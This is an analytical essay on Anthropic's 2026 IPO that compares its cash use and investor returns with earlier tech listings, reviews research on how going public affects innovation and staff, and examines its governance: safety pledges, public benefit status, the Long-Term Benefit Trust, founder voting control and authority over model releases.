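Anthropic first had positive cash flow from operations in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. If it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, as Mowshowitz reports, it had used about $10 billion.

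Anthropic's operating losses provide a check on that figure. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports losses of $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025, and Nolan gives $693 million for the first half of 2026, for a total of $11.7 billion. This total should be somewhat higher than the cash used, because operating losses include shares given to staff, which use no cash.

Anthropic raised about 7,500 times as much as Amazon before listing, in 2026 dollars, but used only four or five times as much to reach the same stage. Relative to revenue, the two companies used nearly the same amount. Amazon had used about 28 cents for each dollar of its 2002 revenue, and Anthropic about 31 cents for each dollar of its annualized revenue in early 2026.

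This comparison probably makes Anthropic look better than it should, because its suppliers have paid for most of the buildings and chips it uses. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, was surprised that the company spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has begun to buy some chips itself, which will use up its capital faster. Its cash flow could easily turn negative again, as Amazon's did after 1998.

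The other companies needed anything from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars:

- Microsoft was profitable long before its IPO and had hardly needed its $1 million. Google made its first annual profit in 2001, two years after its main private round.
- Facebook announced in 2009 that it was covering its costs, having raised roughly $600 million. Most of its private money came in January 2011, so it paid for a reserve, as most of Anthropic's did.
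- Uber's losses had reached about $33 billion by the end of 2022, the year before its first annual operating profit. Its private money would not have lasted that long without the IPO and a good deal of borrowing.
- SpaceX had lost more than $37 billion since its founding, according to Quartz (2026), and was still losing money when it listed.
- OpenAI expects to use up $85 billion in 2026 and 2027 together, more than twice SpaceX's losses over 24 years.

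On this measure OpenAI is the real outlier, and Anthropic looks more like an ordinary fast-growing company that has raised an enormous reserve.

### Who gained from the growth

When a company lists late, private investors and staff get more of the gain from its growth, leaving less for people who can only buy listed shares. The table shows how much the early companies grew after their IPOs.

| Company | Valuation at IPO price | Share price after five years, compared with the IPO price | Company value at the end of 2025 |
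|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $0.5 billion | 15 to 20 times | $3.6 trillion |
| Amazon | $0.4 billion | about 12 times | $2.5 trillion |
| Google | $23 billion | about 5 times | $3.8 trillion |
| Facebook | $81 billion | about 4 times | $1.7 trillion |
| Alibaba | $168 billion | about 2.6 times | $350 billion |
| Uber | $76 billion | about 1.5 times | $170 billion |

(The share prices are adjusted for stock splits, and all figures are rounded.)

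Nearly all of the growth at Microsoft and Amazon came after they listed, when anyone with a brokerage account could buy the stock. Uber was already worth nearly half its 2025 value when it listed. The five-year gains get smaller down the table, but six companies are too few to establish a trend, and the gains also depend on when each company listed. Amazon's five years, for example, included the dot-com crash.

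Anthropic started from a much higher valuation than any of the six. Its shares would have to rise about fourfold to match Facebook's first five years, which would value the existing shares at $4.4 trillion, more than Microsoft, Amazon or Google was worth at the end of 2025. People who bought at the IPO may still do well, but they can't repeat the gains Microsoft's first public shareholders made from 1986 to 2025, because Anthropic would have to be worth about $7,700 trillion, more than ten times all the household wealth in the world.

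Someone who bought Anthropic shares in the March 2025 round, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, had made roughly 15 to 18 times their money by the IPO 20 months later. The company's fully diluted value rose about 24 times, but part of that increase was new investors' cash. By comparison, people who bought shares at Google's IPO made about five times their money in five years.

More investors shared in these gains than in earlier listings. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook at its IPO, and the venture firm Benchmark owned 11% of Uber, while no venture investor held more than 5% of Anthropic. The Inquirer reports that Anthropic had roughly 300 investors by September and OpenAI roughly 230, and at least 95 had invested in both. Fortune (2026) predicted that Amazon and Google would be among the biggest winners from Anthropic's listing.

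Some of the private gains therefore reached ordinary savers indirectly. Anyone who owned Amazon or Alphabet shares, perhaps through an index fund, had an interest in Anthropic, and some mutual funds held its stock directly. But the exposure through Amazon and Alphabet was heavily diluted. If a lab's shares make up 3% of a company's value and then triple, the company's value rises by only about 6%.

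Private investors also took risks that IPO buyers mostly avoided. One Anthropic investor has said that more than 20 venture firms turned the company down in its early days, which suggests that its success was far from obvious. Buyers at the IPO paid much more for a company with proven customers. The return on Anthropic's early shares is partly a reward for taking the earlier risk. But a 15-fold return in under two years looks like much more than a fair reward for those who invested in 2025, who already knew that the product sold.

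### The companies that are missing

Every listed company in the table is famous because it succeeded. Companies that raised large sums and failed would have looked much the same at or shortly before listing.

Webvan, an online grocer, had raised nearly $400 million privately before its IPO in November 1999. The IPO raised another $375 million at a valuation of about $4.8 billion. Its private funding was equal to around 8% of that valuation, compared with 13% for Anthropic. Webvan's revenue in the first half of 1999 was only about $400,000. It went bankrupt in July 2001, and its shareholders lost practically everything.

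The office rental company WeWork withdrew its planned IPO in 2019 after public investors balked at its losses and its founder's control. SoftBank had put more than $10 billion into the company, partly by buying existing shares, and the last private round had valued it at $47 billion. WeWork listed in 2021 by merging with a company already on the stock exchange, at a valuation of about $9 billion, and filed for bankruptcy two years later.

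Including such companies would lower the average gain both before and after listing. Private investors in failed start-ups often lose everything, so Anthropic's early returns are a poor guide to what a typical venture investor earns. Microsoft's gains since its IPO are similarly unrepresentative of what IPO buyers earn. To buy only the six successful companies in the table, an investor would have needed to know in advance which they were.

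A comparison limited to AI labs that go public would also leave out companies such as Inflection AI, which was founded in 2022 and raised about $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped trying to compete with the leading labs. By then it had raised more than Facebook had before it became profitable, but it had no prospect of an IPO in which its investors could sell.

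## What a listing does to research, staff and safety commitments

Comparing listed companies with private ones also involves a selection problem, because companies tend to list when they are doing well, often just after a breakthrough. Their next few years would probably be less impressive even if they stayed private, so someone who simply compared the years before and after the IPO would wrongly attribute the decline to the listing.

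### A natural experiment with the stock market

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, dealt with this by comparing companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew and stayed private. But a company might withdraw because its research was going badly, so Bernstein needed a reason for withdrawing that was unrelated to research.

Stock market falls help researchers compare companies that list with similar companies that don't. Companies usually decide whether to go ahead within about four months of filing to list, and many withdraw if the technology-heavy Nasdaq index falls during the first two. A two-month fall is little guide to whether a particular company's engineers will have good ideas over the next five years, and companies that filed just before a fall looked much like others that filed in the same year.

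To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose 100 companies file before the market rises and 90 of them list, while another 100 file before it falls and 70 list. Over the next five years, other inventors cite the first group's patents 1.1 times as often as is normal in their field, and the second group's 1.2 times as often. The market changed the decision of about 20 companies in each hundred, or 0.2 of each group, so those 20 must account for the whole gap of 0.1. Listing therefore lowered their citation rate by 0.1 divided by 0.2, or 0.5.

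In an early version of the paper, Bernstein (2011) estimated that going public reduced the novelty of a company's patents, measured by citations, by about 50%. A later summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) gives a fall of about 40% over five years. The number of patents did not change, so the companies kept inventing but chose more conventional projects. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), a news report on a separate study, describes a similar pattern in which newly listed companies introduced more innovations, but less groundbreaking ones.

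The decline came partly from skilled inventors leaving and partly from weaker work by those who stayed. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other businesses. Within five years, bought patents made up more than a fifth of their portfolios, and these were better than the ones they produced themselves.

Bernstein considered two explanations for the decline. Managers may prefer projects that are easy to explain to shareholders, or inventors may try less hard once they own less of the company and can sell their shares. The first has some support, because the decline was smaller at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board and so was harder to remove. The data could not rule out the second.

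Almost a third of the IPOs that companies abandoned between 1985 and 2003 were in 2000, according to Stanford, so a good deal of the evidence comes from the dot-com crash.

### Who leaves, and how much companies invest

Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie's *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* (2020) applied Bernstein's method to American census data on all employees, not just inventors. Within three years of an IPO filing, 2.3% of a company's staff had left for key positions at start-ups, compared with 1.5% at public companies in general. Completing the IPO raised this rate by more than five percentage points. Because that increase is over twice the sample's average rate, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

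The effect was strongest in high technology and among younger and better-paid employees. The listed companies increased their workforce by more than 22% in each of the next three years, but they did not hire more people from start-ups to replace those who had left.

Babina and her colleagues think that entrepreneurial staff leave after an IPO because a listed company experiments less. But an IPO also gives employees enough money to start a company, which would produce much the same pattern of departures. Departures from a listed AI lab are a sign that the lab itself has changed only if the first explanation is right.

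The evidence on investment is more mixed. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared public companies with similar private ones. Their private-company data covered about 300,000 company-years from 2001 to 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*. The public companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities, which would make sense if their managers were protecting short-term profits. But the study has no natural experiment, and companies with similar accounts may still differ in other ways. Babina and colleagues cite three other studies in which public companies responded more to opportunities, and one in which access to the stock market improved innovation.

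### From ordinary companies to Anthropic

These results apply only partly to a lab worth more than $1 trillion. Bernstein's method measures the effect of going public on companies whose IPO depended on two months of market movements. Anthropic's IPO hardly depended on them, since it had orders for several times the shares on offer and $131 billion in hand. Its founders also kept control, which should weaken shareholder pressure if Bernstein's first explanation is right.

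The finding on investment applies least well to Anthropic, which has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, mostly on computing. Its shareholders bought the stock because they expect growth, so they are more likely to complain if it invests too slowly than too quickly.

The finding on departures probably applies best to AI labs, because it depends on the circumstances of individual employees. Anthropic's staff had sold some shares in tender offers, so some who wanted to leave could already afford to. But the shares they could sell on the first day of trading were worth more than all their earlier sales, so most of the effect on departures may be yet to come.

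None of these studies measured safety. A move towards conventional projects could mean fewer risky experiments with AI that improves itself, but also less safety research that won't lead to a product for years.

### The case that a listing weakens safety commitments

The usual argument starts with quarterly results. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, an increase of about $5.2 billion. If the company had held back a model for safety reasons and lost half of that growth, its revenue would have been about $2.6 billion, or 15%, lower. A private company could explain this to its investors in confidence, but a listed one has to publish the figure within weeks.

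If investors thought the revenue shortfall was permanent and paid the same multiple of revenue as at the IPO, Anthropic would be worth about $230 billion less. Shares held by current and former staff would account for about $40 billion of that loss. If investors only expected the revenue to arrive a quarter late, the company's value would hardly change.

The pressure to release a model therefore depends on whether investors believe the labs are in a race, and Anthropic has told them that they are. Mowshowitz writes that the core business plan in its prospectus is "closing the loop", meaning using AI to help build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also reports that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will adopt the other measures in a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does.

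Employees also have reason to care about the share price on particular dates. They can sell another 35% of their holdings after the annual results, so withholding a model in January would be unusually expensive for them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not faced that test since listing. Sam Altman has given this pressure as a reason for keeping OpenAI private, which suggests that he takes it seriously or at least thinks others will accept it as a reason.

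On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic priced its IPO, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short text that accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The center's accompanying press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the signatories as a rare coalition.

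The signatories disagree about a great deal else. They include Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel Prize in economics for his work on contracts, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. Guillaume Verdon, better known for arguing that AI should develop faster, also signed. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

The IPO was the occasion for the statement, but its complaints are about things Anthropic did as a private company. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause even if others did not.

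### The pressure that was already there

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from July 2026, recounts that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause training if its models became more powerful than its safeguards could handle. The policy dated from September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion. Some employees told a critic that it bound them to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the sirens. Anthropic abandoned the commitment to pause unilaterally in the same month that private investors valued it at $380 billion.

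Competition probably explains weaker safety commitments better than the stock market does. A lab that pauses alone may just fall behind the others. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every lab a reason to weaken its commitments further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a similar retreat across the industry in July, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed. Preparing for an IPO may still have played some part, since companies start long before they file.

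OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. According to Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), an independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a concern about safety. But the episode shows that employees and investors can overcome a board with full legal authority, even at an unlisted company. Many of the employees who revolted were expecting to sell shares in a tender offer within months.

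### How a listing could help

Supporters of listing can point first to disclosure. Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's contracts, losses and voting rules comes from its prospectus, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because they have to make so little public. But auditors check accounts, not safety tests, and the law mainly requires a company to disclose what would matter to an investor, which may not include a dangerous laboratory result that costs the company nothing.

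A listing also increases what a company may have to pay for false statements. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in an IPO can sue over an important misstatement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can claim the IPO price minus the shares' value when they sue, or minus the sale price if they sold earlier. An investor who paid $83 for an Anthropic share and sold at November's low of $73.85 could claim at most $9.15. One who still held the share in early December, when it traded at about $121, had no loss to claim.

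Liability for a false safety claim depends on how the claim affected the share price, regardless of any harm it did to others. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague promises, such as a general commitment to safety. Fraud law already covered private share sales, so the IPO increased an existing legal risk.

A stronger argument is that listed companies depend less on a few backers. SoftBank could make half of its $40 billion investment in OpenAI conditional on a new corporate structure. The thousands of investors who bought Anthropic's shares can sell them, but they can't ask for the money back or attach conditions to it. This independence has limits, because Anthropic still needs growing revenue to pay its suppliers.

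Finally, employees who become rich through a listing can afford to speak out or leave. Once their shares trade on an exchange, the threat behind OpenAI's old exit agreements also disappears. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, spoke out before a listing. He said the company and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported. A listing makes it financially easier for others to do the same. However, if the most worried employees leave first, those who remain are less likely to object from inside.

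### Public benefit status

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It must also consider the people its conduct affects. This legal form protects directors from investors' lawsuits if they put safety ahead of profit, according to a TechCrunch story that 凤凰网 summarises.

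The public benefit corporation form lets directors choose safety but does much less to make them do so. Anthropic has written that the form permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them directly accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with enough stock can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public's, so most people harmed by an AI model could not sue on that basis.

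The IPO made such a lawsuit far easier to bring. Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of a private company's shares, but at a listed company $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. For Anthropic, 2% of the existing shares was worth about $22 billion at the IPO price, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. A campaign group could now afford enough shares to sue. It would probably lose, though, because the law protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and not completely unreasonable.

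Delaware once required a two-thirds shareholder vote for a company to give up public benefit status. Since 2020 a simple majority has been enough, unless the company's charter requires more, but the board must propose the change first. By default, Anthropic's founders would therefore have the votes to end the status, but they would need support from directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

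Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the stock because of this status, particularly when it led to conflicts such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Trust to provide the accountability that its legal form lacks. The Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who appoint a majority of its directors. Four were in place at the time of the prospectus: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

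The table's description of the old board comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, and its account of the new rules comes from 凤凰网.

| Directors in October 2026 | Who chose them before the IPO | Who chooses the seats now |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei | common shareholders | the founders |
| Yasmin Razavi, of the venture firm Spark Capital | preferred shareholders | the founders |
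| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | the Trust | the Trust, though staff may get a vote on one seat |

Listing therefore did not hand board seats to outside investors. They lost the one they had, and the founders gained it.

If the Trust picks a new director for one designated seat, or removes the director who holds it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to employees, who vote with their Class E stock. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, which Nasdaq's rules allow because the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company", according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

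That single seat can decide who has a majority, because the Trust and the founders each have three of the other seats. Together, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust on the most important decisions. Current and former staff held shares worth about $262 billion at the IPO price, so the people with the deciding vote also have a very large financial interest in the share price. Many of them joined because they care about safety and may well vote that way, but the structure leaves the same voters with both motives.

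Even with all its seats filled, the Trust acts mainly through the directors it picks. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, says the Trust can stop company decisions. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management.

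The trustees choose their own successors. How the Trust itself can be changed is harder to assess because its agreement is not public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. The company could enforce the agreement, as could groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. Anthropic has changed its share classes since then, and outsiders can't tell how the founders' votes would count towards the majority needed for an amendment.

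### The founders' votes

Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a general vote, according to the prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of those votes, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders also own about 22% of the ordinary voting shares, which brings their total to roughly 61% of the vote when they all agree. If most of them can't agree, the Class F votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders.

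Founders often get extra votes, and nearly half of the technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. At Anthropic, the extra votes were meant to protect its leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Suppliers' shares mostly carry no votes, so suppliers have to rely on their contracts for influence. Anthropic also put 847 million non-voting shares, worth about $70 billion at the IPO price, into its Public Benefit Fund.

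The Class F share is the strongest protection against quarterly pressure, since no fund can remove the founders over a bad quarter. But its value depends on the founders' judgement. Those who signed the November statement think Anthropic's leaders are part of the danger, and if they are right, the share makes things worse.

Public shareholders can't vote to remove the share. It lapses after fewer than three of the seven founders have been in their joint company for 90 days in a row. When it lapses, the board splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor would need more than one annual election to win the seats that the Trust doesn't control.

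### Risk factors

The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning few companies give their investors. But Mowshowitz finds that it mentions these risks only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary business risks, and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

The main legal purpose of risk factors is to warn buyers, which makes it harder for them to complain later. Disclosing a risk this way doesn't oblige the company to reduce it. The warnings help a safety-minded board in one way, because shareholders have a weaker case against a company for putting safety before profit if it told them it may do so.

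SEC staff can ask for clearer warnings, and IPO buyers can sue if a warning hid something the company already knew. Otherwise Anthropic controls the text and can rewrite it in each annual report.

### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, two of the directors the Trust chose. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule giving the board the final say on releasing a dangerous model. If no such rule exists, management decides unless the directors step in.

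Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of the commercial company, although many of the foundation's other directors do. Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough, so to halt a release, the committee has to be willing to overrule that decision. OpenAI would find it hard to drop this arrangement quietly before its listing because it agreed to it with the attorney general.
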